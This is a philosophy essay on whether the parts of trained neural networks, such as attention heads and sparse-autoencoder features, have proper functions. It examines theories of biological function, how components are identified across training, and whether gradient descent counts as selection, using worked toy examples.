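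The reply also fails when every item of the kind has the same defect. Suppose an infection destroys the optic nerve of every living member of a species of bird. No working nerves are left to set the standard, so on the propensity account the nerves have no function and therefore are not defective. The retina loses its function as well, because its usual surroundings now include a dead nerve. This description is plainly wrong on the day after the infection, though it might be right after many generations of blind birds, much as we say that an ostrich's wings are no longer for flying. On a selected effects theory, every nerve would still have its function but fail to perform it. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga raises a further difficulty with the case of a tyrant who kills everyone whose eyesight has not been ruined, which shows that a defect can itself help its bearer to survive.

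### What a network has in place of survival

To apply the propensity account to a network, we need a substitute for survival. One candidate is low loss, which researchers can measure, but a trained network's weights stay in a file however badly it predicts. Continued deployment is more like survival, because companies withdraw models that people stop using. It can conflict with low loss, since an attention head that made a chatbot flatter its users might keep the chatbot in service while making its predictions worse. Being copied is more like reproduction, but people copy a model partly because of its licence or size, and no attention head contributes to either.

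Bigelow and Pargetter suggest extending their account to artifacts. On this proposal, an artifact has a function when it has a propensity to be selected because of the relevant effect. The relevant selectors are the people who choose it now, and need not include its original designer. People select whole models, usually without knowing that a particular head exists, so a head would have a function only through its contribution to whatever makes people choose the model. Low loss would then matter to the extent that people want good predictions.

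Even if we settle on low loss, we still have to choose the habitat. Suppose that ablating an induction head raises the loss by 0.08 on the training text and lowers it by 0.03 on the text that users enter. These figures are invented, but such a difference could arise if the training text were mostly novels and news stories and users mostly entered staff lists. In novels and news stories, a second "Orla" is usually the same Orla Finch as before. In staff lists, where many people share a first name, the second is usually somebody else, and the head promotes the wrong surname.

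If the training text is the natural habitat, the head has the function of copying. If the users' text is the habitat, it doesn't, and it isn't malfunctioning either, because there is nothing useful that it fails to do. The habitat could also be a mixture. If a proportion q of the text comes from users, the head lowers the average loss by

0.08(1 − q) − 0.03q = 0.08 − 0.11q

This is positive as long as q is below 8/11, or about 73%. We can't determine from the measurements what q should be. On Bigelow and Pargetter's view of changing environments, the habitat is the training text at first and becomes the users' text at some vague later date. The head would then lose its function although none of the network's weights had changed. This could not happen on a selected effects theory, because what users enter can't change what happened during training.

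A head's habitat also includes the rest of the network. The circularity is easier to avoid here because the other weights in a finished network are fixed, so we can specify them exactly without asking whether they work properly. Shared defects are a harder problem. Copies of a released model normally have identical weights, so a head that is broken in one copy is broken in all of them. We could find a majority of working heads to compare it with only in earlier versions or other networks, and only if we could say which of their heads are of the same kind.

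Duplicate parts raise a further difficulty for the propensity account. A person's second kidney improves the chances of survival because the first might fail, but the heads in a finished network don't wear out. If two heads do exactly the same job and either is enough, neither makes a difference to the loss while the other is there. The account would then give the second kidney a function but not either head, even though all of them are backups.

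### What a part would contribute

In *A Modal Theory of Function*, Bence Nanay (2010) tries to allow for malfunction without appealing to history or to other items of the same kind. He avoids kinds because he thinks we usually sort traits into kinds by their functions, which would make a definition based on kinds circular. On his account, a trait's function depends on what that individual trait would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness if it did a certain thing. A heart that skips a beat has the function of pumping at that moment because, if it were pumping, it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness.

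Philosophers often analyse such claims in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The less a world differs from ours, the closer it is. On Nanay's definition, doing F is a function of a trait at a given time when there is a relatively close world in which the trait does F and thereby contributes to fitness, and that world is closer than any in which the trait does F without contributing to fitness. The heart of an accidental double meets this condition, so it has a function despite having no history.

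One objection is that this account gives every trait far too many functions, since almost any trait would be useful if it did something useful. Scratching one's ear would help if it killed approaching predators, but Nanay excludes this function because the worlds in which scratching does so are very distant. He also considers whether his left foot has the function of paddling. He concludes that it doesn't, because in the closest worlds where it paddles, he is swimming in the ordinary way and his fitness is unaffected. He accepts that paddling may be a function of the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps's left foot.

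Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, argues that this still counts too many effects as functions. People who enjoy a nightingale's song might well feed the bird, so giving people pleasure would be a function of the song, and holding up glasses would be a function of noses. A trait would even have the function of doing anything a likely future mutation would enable it to do. Nanay's defence is that our explanatory project determines which worlds are close enough to consider. Artiga objects that if anybody's project will do, hearts lack functions for anyone with odd enough interests. If only scientists' projects count, they will tend to pick out the effects that scientists already regard as functions, which is what a theory of function was supposed to explain. Nanay could answer that functions are close to usefulness, as he says elsewhere in his paper, but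 then he may no longer be describing proper functions.

Artiga also argues that the modal theory gives some traits too few functions. If a person's retina and optic nerve are both damaged, the nerve is still damaged in the closest world where the retina responds to light, so the response achieves nothing. On this theory, the retina therefore has no function, although it would have one if the nerve were healthy. The theory also cannot distinguish vestigial traits from malformed ones. A kiwi's wings are vestigial, while a sparrow's wings ought to work even if they are badly malformed. If the worlds in which each bird flies are equally distant from ours, the theory has to treat both pairs of wings alike.

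These problems carry over to networks. Suppose an edit breaks an induction head. On Nanay's theory, the head can still have the function of copying, since the network's loss would be lower if the head copied. But the loss would also be lower if a neighbouring head that has never copied anything did the copying. Unless we restrict the possible worlds by what we already think each head is for, copying is a function of both heads. Nanay's theory also gives functions narrow descriptions. He says that grasping in general may not be a function of his hand, although grasping food when he is hungry is. Similarly, the induction head might have the function of copying a surname when the text returns to the same person, but not of copying in general.

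### Contributing to a goal

In cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, a goal is a state that a system tends to reach by adjusting to disturbances. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, gives the example of a target-seeking missile, which can reach its target from many starting points and correct its course when deflected. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, and later Boorse, took a part's function to be its contribution to such a goal. Capraru makes some use of the cybernetic idea but doesn't think that reaching a state in this way is enough to give anything a purpose.

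Dong and Piccinini drop the requirement that the system steer itself towards its goals. In their account, a function is a regular contribution by a type of trait to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to its helping others. Lucky benefits don't count because they aren't regular, so headaches don't have the function of escaping bombs even if one sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office. The trait must also make its contribution at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so digestion isn't malfunctioning when it slows down during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood. This improves on simply asking whether a trait helps, but "appropriate" needs a definition that doesn't already refer to proper functioning. A failing heart keeps its function because hearts in general contribute to survival, so the account has the same difficulty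 with shared defects as the propensity account.

A finished network doesn't have a goal in the missile's sense with regard to its weights, because nothing in the network reverses a change to a weight. During training, gradient descent will usually bring the loss down again from the altered weights. The system with a goal is therefore the network together with its training procedure, and that system ceases to exist when training ends. Dong and Piccinini's list of goals is for organisms, although they want their account to cover tools as well. On that approach, a head would get its function from the goals of the network's users. The induction head in the invented example could then have a function for a novelist but none for someone who works with staff lists.

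### Maintaining the system that maintains the part

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, organizational accounts share the idea that a trait has the function of doing F when doing F helps maintain the organisation of a complex system, which in turn keeps the trait in existence. For example, the heart's pumping supplies oxygen to the whole body, including the heart's own cells. This requirement excludes many accidental benefits, since holding up glasses does nothing to keep a nose in existence. Some versions base function on what the trait has contributed in the past and others on what it is disposed to contribute, but none requires natural selection.

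García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) give a related account in physical terms in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*. They argue that natural selection does no work and only filters organisms whose parts already function. In their view, a function is the present work by which an organism counteracts its own tendency toward disorder.

The requirement also seems to exclude some real functions. Capraru cites an argument by Artiga and Manolo Martínez that organizational accounts cannot explain the functions of sperm and eggs, which contribute to the next generation, without becoming theories about the past. Capraru adds the case of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that may alter the behaviour of its host mouse in a way that spreads the parasite. Spreading the parasite seems to be the function of the altered behaviour, even though the behaviour does not help the mouse, or the mouse and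 parasite together, to survive.

This account fits attention heads less well than hearts. People and other machines repair the head, power the computer and preserve the file that contains the weights, and copying "Finch" from one place to another does none of this. Perhaps the self-maintaining system is the company that runs the network, since good predictions attract customers, whose payments keep the servers on. But the head would then have a function on this account only if the company's survival kept the head in existence. Companies often prosper while retiring old models, and the income from a successful model may help to pay for its replacement.

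## Identifying the component without presupposing its function

A heart that cannot pump counts as defective because earlier hearts pumped, or because hearts in general do. Either way, we compare it with other hearts, so we have to know which other things are hearts. Nanay argues that we can't know this without already knowing what hearts are for. If he is right, the same difficulty applies to attention heads.

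### Nanay's circle

The argument in *A Modal Theory of Function* has three steps:

1. An item's function depends on what other items of the same type did or tend to do.
2. What makes something an item of that type is, at least in part, its function.
3. A theory that explains functions by types therefore explains functions by functions.

The argument depends on the second step, which Nanay defends by ruling out the alternatives. Shape doesn't make something a heart, because hearts differ in shape between species and a malformed heart is still a heart. Causal role doesn't either, because a malformed heart may have lost that role. Common descent is a better criterion, but it groups too much together. An eagle's wings and the forelegs of an ancient amphibian descend from the same ancestral limbs, and if they were the same type, eagles' wings would have the function of crawling.

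Nanay argues that counting only recent relatives still presupposes function. The eagle's eye and the amphibian's eye seem to be of one type, although they are as far apart in time as the wing and the foreleg. The only difference he can find is that selection kept favouring the same thing in eyes but came to favour something new in forelimbs.

That conclusion does not seem to follow. Selected effects theories explain the function of eyes by a historical fact about what selection favoured in them, and we can sort eyes by that fact without using the notion of function. Kiritani (2011) makes a similar reply in *Function and Modality*, sorting traits by common descent together with what ancestral traits contributed, which is at most a causal role in Cummins's sense. For example, digging nests is a causal role of sea turtles' flippers even though, on Kiritani's account, selection did not favour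 flippers for digging. On this proposal, a malformed heart still belongs with other hearts because it shares their descent and ancestral hearts pumped.

### Lineages

*Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions* (Rosenberg and Neander, 2012) starts from lineages instead of types. A woman's heart is on the same lineage as her mother's heart and her daughter's. If selection favoured pumping along some stretch of the lineage, the organs on that stretch have the function of pumping and form a type. Selection therefore determines both function and type, so we don't have to explain either in terms of the other.

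In *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context*, Nanay (2012) answers that we cannot identify the lineage without already using types. To say that a woman's heart belongs to the same lineage as her mother's heart, we must first pick out one of the mother's organs as a heart.

Capraru (2018), in *Note on the individuation of biological traits*, breaks the lineage into short steps. Two organs that each share a lineage with a third also share it with each other. We can therefore link a person's kidney to that of a primate ten million years ago by connecting each kidney to the parent's, without needing a description that fits both. To make each connection, we describe the inherited genes and chemical signals that produced the parent's kidney and the child's. Neander had argued that we can't define mammalian ear bones, which descend from the gill arches of jawless fish, without mentioning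 hearing. Capraru replies that we don't have to define them, only to show that a child's came from mechanisms inherited from those that produced the parents'. Rosenberg and Neander had also pointed out that evolution can eventually replace all the genes behind a trait, so that only their functions stay the same. But it doesn't replace them all in one generation, so we can still describe each step in physical terms.

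This seems to me a good answer to Nanay, provided biologists can distinguish, in physical terms, the mechanisms that produce a kidney from those that produce a liver. Capraru gives a reason to expect that they can over one generation, since development changes so little in that time.

Some defenders of selected effects theories think the circle may be harmless, because we can sometimes define two notions together, but that relying on types leads to a harmful regress. The regress might go like this. Suppose an organ is a heart only if it has the function of pumping, and it has this function only if earlier hearts pumped. Those earlier organs were hearts only if still earlier hearts pumped, and so on. But the first organ that pumped had no hearts before it, so it wasn't a heart. The next one therefore had no hearts before it either, and by the same reasoning there has never been a heart.

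The remedy is a selected effects theory that doesn't mention types. An organ could get its function from what its own predecessors did, whether or not those predecessors were hearts. We would still have to pick out the individual organs. *Token physicalism and functional individuation* argues that even this is a problem in biology, because researchers often rely on function to say what counts as one entity. For example, we may need to know what a heart does to say where it ends and the attached blood vessels begin.

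### Picking out a part of a network

An attention head has clearer boundaries than a heart. Researchers usually name a head by its position, so head 5.1 is head 1 in layer 5, and this name specifies exactly which weights belong to it without mentioning what it does. The layer matters to how the network works, because a head in layer 5 can use what earlier layers have added. The head number is only a label, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs and the order of addition makes no difference. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows algebraically that swapping all the weights of heads 5.1 and 5.4 would leave the layer's output unchanged for every input. Position therefore identifies a head within one network, but the heads called 5.1 in two separately trained networks may have nothing in common except their layer.

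We can also pick out a direction in the space of vectors. A direction is a list of numbers, so specifying one doesn't presuppose a function, but we need some reason to pick that direction over the others. What an attention head computes does not always give us one. A head uses a list of numbers for the current position, the *query*, and another for each earlier position, the *key*. It scores an earlier position by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the results. If the query is (2, 3) and the key is (4, 1), the score is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, the score is 4 × 2 + 3 × 1, which is still 11. Applying the same rotation to the queries and keys also leaves the scores unchanged, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) uses this symmetry to combine models. So the scores give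 us no reason to treat the first entry of a query, rather than some other direction, as a component.

Researchers often look for directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rebuild each of the first network's vectors by combining a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. This method doesn't presuppose that the features have functions, but it doesn't give a unique answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Autoencoders that each learned about 131,000 features from one part of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. A design that limits how many features can be active at once was less consistent than an older one that penalises their total activity. Paulo and Belrose conclude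 that the features are a useful way of dividing up the space of vectors, not a complete list of what the model really uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the disagreement is less serious than the 30% suggests. The features that recur across autoencoders carry most of the information needed to rebuild the vectors and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually, and most respond to rare details of wording. In an artificial example where the researchers knew the right answer, different autoencoders could find the same plane, or a similar small region of the space, but divide it differently. Two surveyors could likewise describe the same field, one by how far north and east each point is and the other by how far northeast and northwest.

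This affects what can have a proper function. The language model was trained before the autoencoders, so its training can't have selected one autoencoder's way of dividing the plane over another's. Even if the plane has a function, the individual directions in it need not have one. Before ascribing a function to an individual feature, I would want it to reappear in autoencoders trained with different starting weights and settings, although that would only show that there was something to ascribe a function to.

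Researchers also pick out components by causal role. The term "induction head" already describes what a head does, and researchers apply it by testing whether a head does this. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, gave three language models 2,000 sequences of mostly random tokens in which a pair AB appeared and A later appeared again. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if its attention to the relevant earlier position was more than 50 times a baseline for other positions.

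Such a test presupposes a causal role but not a proper function, so it isn't circular. However, a head that is supposed to copy but doesn't would fail the test and so wouldn't count as an induction head, which means that no induction head could ever malfunction. To include such heads, we would have to define induction heads as heads that are supposed to copy, and that definition presupposes a proper function.

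The induction test can also miss a head that ablation shows to be important. Xu found a head in one model, OLMoE, that attended from a token to its earlier occurrence but never passed the test. Removing it lowered accuracy on the copying task by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Induction requires finding the earlier occurrence, so this head is part of the mechanism even though the test does not classify it as an induction head.

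### Following the same weights through training

The fourth way is to follow a component's weights through training. Developers of some models publish *checkpoints*, which are copies of all the weights saved at different training steps. Head 5.1 at step 10,000 descends from head 5.1 at step 1,000, because gradient descent computes each new weight from the old weight in the same place. We can follow the 9,000 small changes between them without knowing what the head does at either step, much as Capraru follows a kidney from parent to child.

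A head's position is only a guide to its lineage. If an engineer swapped heads 5.1 and 5.4 at step 5,000, together with any records the training procedure keeps for each weight, training would continue as before, but the descendant of the old head 5.1 would now be called 5.4. The lineage also includes failures, which the causal-role test could not include, since a head that stops copying still descends from the head that copied. Tracing the lineage tells us which earlier head to ask about, but does not show that selection acted on it.

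A single weight or neuron has a lineage of the same kind. A circuit is harder to trace, because researchers decide which heads and neurons belong to it by measuring what they contribute to some task. Each of these parts has its own lineage, but they count as one circuit only because they share a causal role.

Feature directions are even harder to follow. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints, 28 for each of two models, and then matches the features. Two matched features may be very similar, but neither autoencoder descends from the other. A *crosscoder*, as used in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), partly avoids this problem by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also uses crosscoders, but cautions that they follow features only approximately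 and do not reveal the true ones. Capraru's point about short steps suggests that comparing the network after every update would work better. A direction would presumably move very little each time, so we could follow it as we follow a weight, but published checkpoints are usually hundreds or thousands of steps apart.

### When a role moves to another head

Even with a perfect record of the weights, identifying the component is a problem because causal roles can move from one head to another. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural past the singular "cabinet". The paper's main model, Pythia-1b, got 99% of test sentence pairs right after 2,000 training steps and about 95% after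 143,000, but the heads behind this behaviour changed. Early on, heads 15.7 and 15.2 carried nearly all the information. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training.

The neurons changed less than the heads. Of the 21 neurons that Yao and colleagues identified as most responsible at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most responsible at the end of training. As head 13.7 took over, most of the important neurons switched from working with head 15.7 to sending information to head 13.7 or using its output. Yao and colleagues also followed ten smaller models with different random starting weights, and none had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

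Head 13.7 doesn't descend from head 15.7, so it can't have inherited its function from that earlier head. If its function is to carry information about number, this must be because of something in its own history, or because the training procedure gives it a derived function. The role stayed much the same in the network but passed to a different lineage. The reverse happened in the evolution of ear bones, where the lineage continued from gill arches but the role changed.

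Xu found similar changes in induction heads. In each of his three models, only about a third of the heads that passed the induction test either when the circuit first formed or at the end passed it both times. In one model, the low overlap was entirely due to new heads joining. In the other two, strong early heads also lost the copying pattern, and whether they still mattered depended on what they did next. Three heads in Pythia-1b ended up attending mostly to the first token of the text, whatever it was. Removing them lowered accuracy on the copying task by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but slightly raised it at the end. Head 6.1 in OLMoE instead came to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. It no longer passed the induction test, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points.

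The question of whether head 6.1 is still an induction head resembles Nanay's question about the wing and the foreleg. The head descends from an induction head and still contributes to induction, but it now does a different part of the work. On a selected effects theory, we don't need to decide whether it still counts as an induction head before we trace its lineage and ask what training favoured in it at each stage, if training favours anything in the required sense.

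A role can also pass between heads in the same layer. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a task in which head 7.4 contributed early, head 7.5 was prominent at step 3,000, and head 7.2 still contributed at the end. By step 32,000, removing either head 7.4 or head 7.5 improved measured performance. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that heads often moved from inactivity into specialised roles and back. A head's label at the final checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to what that head did earlier.

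A circuit's method of completing a task can be more stable than its parts. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how models choose the right name to complete a sentence, and found no dramatic change in the method when heads joined or left the circuit. We could therefore ascribe the function to the circuit even as its heads change, but to allow for malfunction, we would need to identify the circuit over time by something other than what it does. Otherwise, a circuit that stopped doing its task would no longer count as the same circuit.

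### Matching heads across separate runs

Suppose developers train two networks with the same design and the same text but different random starting weights, and both develop induction heads. No chain of weight updates connects a head in one network to a head in the other, and corresponding heads needn't have the same number. Researchers usually match such heads by what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares attention scores, which show how strongly a head relates each token to every other and so mean the same thing in both networks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) repeats the same tests on nine networks with different starting weights to look for heads that help resolve ambiguous words. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) uses attention patterns to pick out heads that attend to the previous token. It reports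 that these heads appear earlier in larger models, but warns that the pattern alone doesn't establish a head's function.

Matching by behaviour is a reasonable way to compare working heads, but it can't group a head that copies with a head in another network that was supposed to copy but never learned to. The two heads share no lineage either, so the only remaining reason to put them in the same type is that both are *supposed* to copy. That is what we wanted the type to explain, so this reasoning brings back Nanay's circle.

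One could match the weights instead. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a method that pairs the heads of two models by how closely their weights correspond, without using information about what the heads do. Like sorting hearts by shape, this method has trouble with malformed cases. It can also miss working heads, because we can rescale or rotate the queries and keys without changing the attention scores. Even a head that matched exactly would resemble its counterpart without being related to it by descent, as in Millikan's example of driftwood shaped like an oar.

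Another reply is that the two heads share an origin in the training procedure. Griffiths says something similar about malformed hearts, which are hearts because they were produced by the same developmental mechanisms as normal hearts. In a network, however, the same procedure produces every head. Before training, the heads within a layer differ only in their random initial weights, and none is designated to become an induction head. A common origin can therefore make them all attention heads, but it doesn't determine which ones ought to copy.

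This is a bigger problem for propensity accounts than for selected effects theories. If a propensity account explains malfunction by comparing a broken head with others of its kind, it needs a way to identify those heads in other networks. Under a selected effects theory, we can start with a single head and look only at its history. If that history gives it the function of copying, and a head in another network has the same function because of its own history, we can then call both induction heads, even if one has since stopped copying.

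## Deciding whether gradient descent counts as selection

People who write about machine learning often say that training "selects" useful weights, though this may be only a manner of speaking. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network, rather than breeding many networks and discarding the worse ones. On selected effects theories, only things that selection has acted on have functions, so whether these theories apply to networks depends on whether training is close enough to selection.

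### The case for

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that gradient descent is close enough to selection. One of his examples is AlexNet, a network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories. After some training, pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity inside the network. Further training tends to preserve weights that lead from this pattern to the label "panda" and changes weights that have the wrong effects. We can therefore explain why the preserved weights are there by what they did, as we can with hearts.

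Butlin finds the same five elements in selection and learning:

1. an entity whose features can be preserved or modified;
2. an environment;
3. inputs from the environment to the entity;
4. outputs that have effects on the environment;
5. feedback that determines which features last.

Natural selection changes a population through feedback from the number of offspring, whereas training changes a single system through feedback from its errors. Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but he follows Shea in holding that a feature stabilised by such feedback has the function of producing the effect that stabilised it. He adds that every real form of learning came from natural selection or design and so has functions of its own, which is not true of Boorse's gas leak.

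Butlin thinks a system gets goals only if its training takes account of how its outputs affect its later inputs, as reinforcement learning does. In pre-training, a language model's guess about the next word doesn't affect which text it gets next. On his view, then, pre-training doesn't give the model goals, though its parts can still have functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make a similar comparison in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Training is more likely to retain configurations of weights that reduce error, much as traits that increase fitness are more likely to persist. The crucial difference, they say, is that mutation is random while training moves the weights towards lower loss, but they don't think this matters to theories that base representation on function. They argue that in both cases an optimisation process makes it clear what it means to have a goal and to pursue it normally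 or abnormally.

Minimising loss is not enough to show that gradient descent creates functions, because some processes that minimise a quantity create none. A bead sliding down the side of a bowl of thick syrup moves roughly as gradient descent would, with height in place of loss, and nobody thinks the bead's position has a function.

A mathematical result provides a better reply to the worry about directed change. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) consider training by trial and error. Each step adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss. If the loss has not risen, the procedure keeps the new weights. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps them with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old ones. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, for very small changes,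 this amounts to gradient descent with random noise added. Averaged over many runs, it is plain gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the random changes. If the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss, it is still a form of gradient descent, but with rescaled steps. The proof applies to networks of any layout, and simulations show that the correspondence can also hold for changes that are not vanishingly small. The correspondence does not extend to schemes in which populations of networks communicate or the layout mutates.

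Trial and error of this kind varies the weights at random and keeps changes because of their effects. If it counts as selection, where the weights end up is no reason to exclude gradient descent, since on average both procedures take them to the same place. Whitelam and colleagues also point out that the trial-and-error procedure needs only one copy of the network, not a population.

But on selected effects theories, whether something has a function depends on the process that produced it as well as the result. Trial and error makes and tests each change before keeping it, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move without testing the alternatives. Whitelam and colleagues also adapted their proof from an older result about a particle moving in a field of force, much like the bead in the bowl. The mathematics holds for things with and without functions, so it can't settle whether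 a network's parts have them.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is that there is only one network. Stripes were selected because striped zebras did better than plain zebras that actually existed alongside them. At any step of training, only one version of head 5.1 exists, so there is no version with different weights for it to outperform.

It is less clear whether gradient descent involves copying. Suppose an update changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.48. If the weight had been 0.60, with the same slope, the update would have changed it to 0.58. The new weight is therefore a reproduction of the old one in Millikan's sense, but only in the way that the Earth's position next year reproduces its position this year. Each version of the head replaces the one before, so this copying never increases the number of heads.

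Whether change is directed also matters, although selection doesn't require randomness. A scientist could calculate, for every zebra embryo, whether darker stripes would mean fewer bites, and alter the embryo accordingly. The stripes would then be there because they reduce bites, but no plain zebra would have lost out to a striped one. We would explain the stripes by the scientist's calculation, and any function they had would come from her. Gradient descent also calculates each change in advance, so the difference between directed and undirected change, which Goldstein and Levinstein set aside, does affect what explains the result.

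The most serious objection is that gradient descent adjusts a weight using the slope of the loss, which measures how the loss would change if the weight were slightly different. A weight of exactly zero contributes nothing to the prediction but can still receive the largest increase in the network. According to selected effects theories, by contrast, hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts actually pumped. The strength of this objection depends on how the network is built, as a small example shows.

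### Two paths to one prediction

Suppose a network has to predict a number z, which varies from example to example with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It receives two inputs, x₁ = z and x₂ = 0.5z. Either would be enough on its own, but the second is a weaker signal. In the simplest network, each input has one weight, and the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The error on each example is then e × z, where

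e = 1 − w₁ − 0.5w₂

Take the loss to be half the average squared error, which is e²/2. Its slope is −e for w₁ and −0.5e for w₂. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, the weights change at these rates:

w₁: e

w₂: 0.5e

So w₁ always gains twice as much as w₂. Suppose both start at 0.01. When w₁ has gained d, w₂ has gained 0.5d, and training ends when the error reaches zero:

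(0.01 + d) + 0.5(0.01 + 0.5d) = 1

This gives d = 0.788, so the weights end near 0.80 and 0.40.

Now give each input a path with two weights in a row, a and b. The input is multiplied by a and then by b, so the strength of the path is u = a × b, and e = 1 − u₁ − 0.5u₂. A change in a reaches the output only through b, so the slope for a is multiplied by b, and the slope for b is multiplied by a. In path 1, a grows at the rate e × b. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and u = a². The strength then grows at 2a times the rate for a, which is 2a × e × a, or 2eu. The same reasoning for path 2, whose signal is half as strong, gives

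u₁: 2e × u₁

u₂: e × u₂

Each path grows in proportion to its present strength, and path 1 grows twice as fast for its size. By the time path 2 has multiplied its strength by k, path 1 has multiplied its own by k². If both start at a strength of 0.01, training ends when

0.01k² + 0.5 × 0.01k = 1

The solution is k = 9.75, so the paths end near 0.95 and 0.10.

The paths in the second network grow like two strains of bacteria. A strain grows in proportion to the number of bacteria already present, and one with twice the growth rate soon makes up most of the population. Path 1's share of the total strength rises from 50% to 91%. A path whose two weights are both zero never grows, however useful it would be, because changing either weight has no effect while the other is zero. In the same way, a strain with no bacteria cannot reproduce. In the first network, the share of w₁ rises only to 66%,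 and the size of a weight doesn't affect how fast it grows. If w₂ had started at exactly zero, it would still have ended near 0.40.

The second network also provides a partial answer to the objection about credit. We can measure path 1's contribution by how much the loss would rise without it, which is eu₁ + u₁²/2. While the path is weak, the last term is tiny, so the path's growth rate of 2eu₁ is about twice its contribution. This relationship does not hold later in training. By the end, path 1 is responsible for nearly all the accuracy but has stopped growing, because no error is left to reduce.

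How closely this resembles selection depends on where training starts. If both paths start at 0.25 instead of 0.01, they end near 0.78 and 0.44, close to the result without layers. If path 2 starts at 0.25 and path 1 at 0.01, path 2 ends near 1.39 and path 1 near 0.31, so a larger starting value can outweigh a stronger signal. Biologists are familiar with this kind of luck, but because of it we can't infer from a path's final strength alone that training favoured it over the other.

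The remaining difference is that a strain of bacteria grows by producing more bacteria, while a path only gets stronger. The path's growth has the mathematical form of reproduction, but it doesn't produce any new individuals.

### What the formal comparisons show

*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) derives equations of the same form for networks whose pathways are switched on and off by gates. In a three-layer version, each layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two layers' strengths and the remaining error. The middle layer serves every task, while each set of weights in the outer layers serves only the tasks with a particular input or output. When all the layers are equally strong, a middle layer that serves n times as many tasks as an outer set of weights grows n times as fast. Attention heads don't obey such simple equations, but the multiplication occurs in any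 layered network, because the slope for an early weight depends on what the later weights pass on.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, compares selection and learning in more general terms. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average into two parts. One is due to some types becoming more common, and the other to changes within the types. Frank rewrites it as

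change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance, meaning how much better the population or system would do if a trait or weight were larger. The metric determines how far a given force moves each trait or weight. Bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps. In natural selection, the metric is the variation in the population, so even a large advantage changes nothing if every animal is the same. In plain gradient descent, the metric is the step size, which is the same for every weight.

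This doesn't prove that gradient descent is a kind of selection. Frank describes his law as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis", and it also fits procedures that nobody would call selection, such as Newton's method for finding the maximum of a function. Taken literally, the Price equation counts against the comparison. Training a single network involves no variation between networks, so the part of the change due to selection is zero, and all of training is change within one type. Frank gets from populations to single networks by letting the variation shrink to zero and taking the metric from elsewhere. He also notes that, with enough noise, the positions a network passes through during training can be treated as a sample from a population. But these are stages of one network, and the later stages don't outcompete the earlier ones.

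The comparison does help show where something like selection might be found. Frank also writes natural selection in terms of how common each type is, with each type's current frequency as the metric. In the layered network, the strength of each path plays the role of frequency, while the network with one weight per input has no equivalent. So if gradient descent resembles selection, the candidates for selection are the parts of a network, not the network as a whole. The match is imperfect because frequencies must add up to one, so one type can become more common only if another becomes less common, whereas both paths in the example grew stronger.

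### Weight decay

In the layered network, path 2 falls behind but never shrinks. It ends about ten times as strong as it began. A theory that bases functions on persistence needs some parts to disappear while others remain, and many training procedures have a feature that can bring this about. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = old weight − step size × (slope + decay × old weight)

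With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, a weight that makes no difference to the loss is multiplied by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999 at each step. It halves in about 693 steps, and after 10,000 steps less than a ten-thousandth of it is left. A weight of 0.5 stays at 0.5 only if the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is −0.005, meaning that a slightly larger weight would still lower the loss. Without decay, a useless weight would keep its value indefinitely, so decay makes a weight's persistence depend on its continuing effect on the loss.

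Frank classes regularisation, which includes weight decay, as bias rather than force. That seems right for the decay itself, because it shrinks useful and useless weights in the same proportion, and the loss determines which of them recover.

Decay makes little difference to the network with one weight per input, whose weights settle near 0.79 and 0.40. In the layered network it removes the weaker path. The strengths now change at these rates:

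u₁: 2u₁(e − 0.01)

u₂: 2u₂(0.5e − 0.01)

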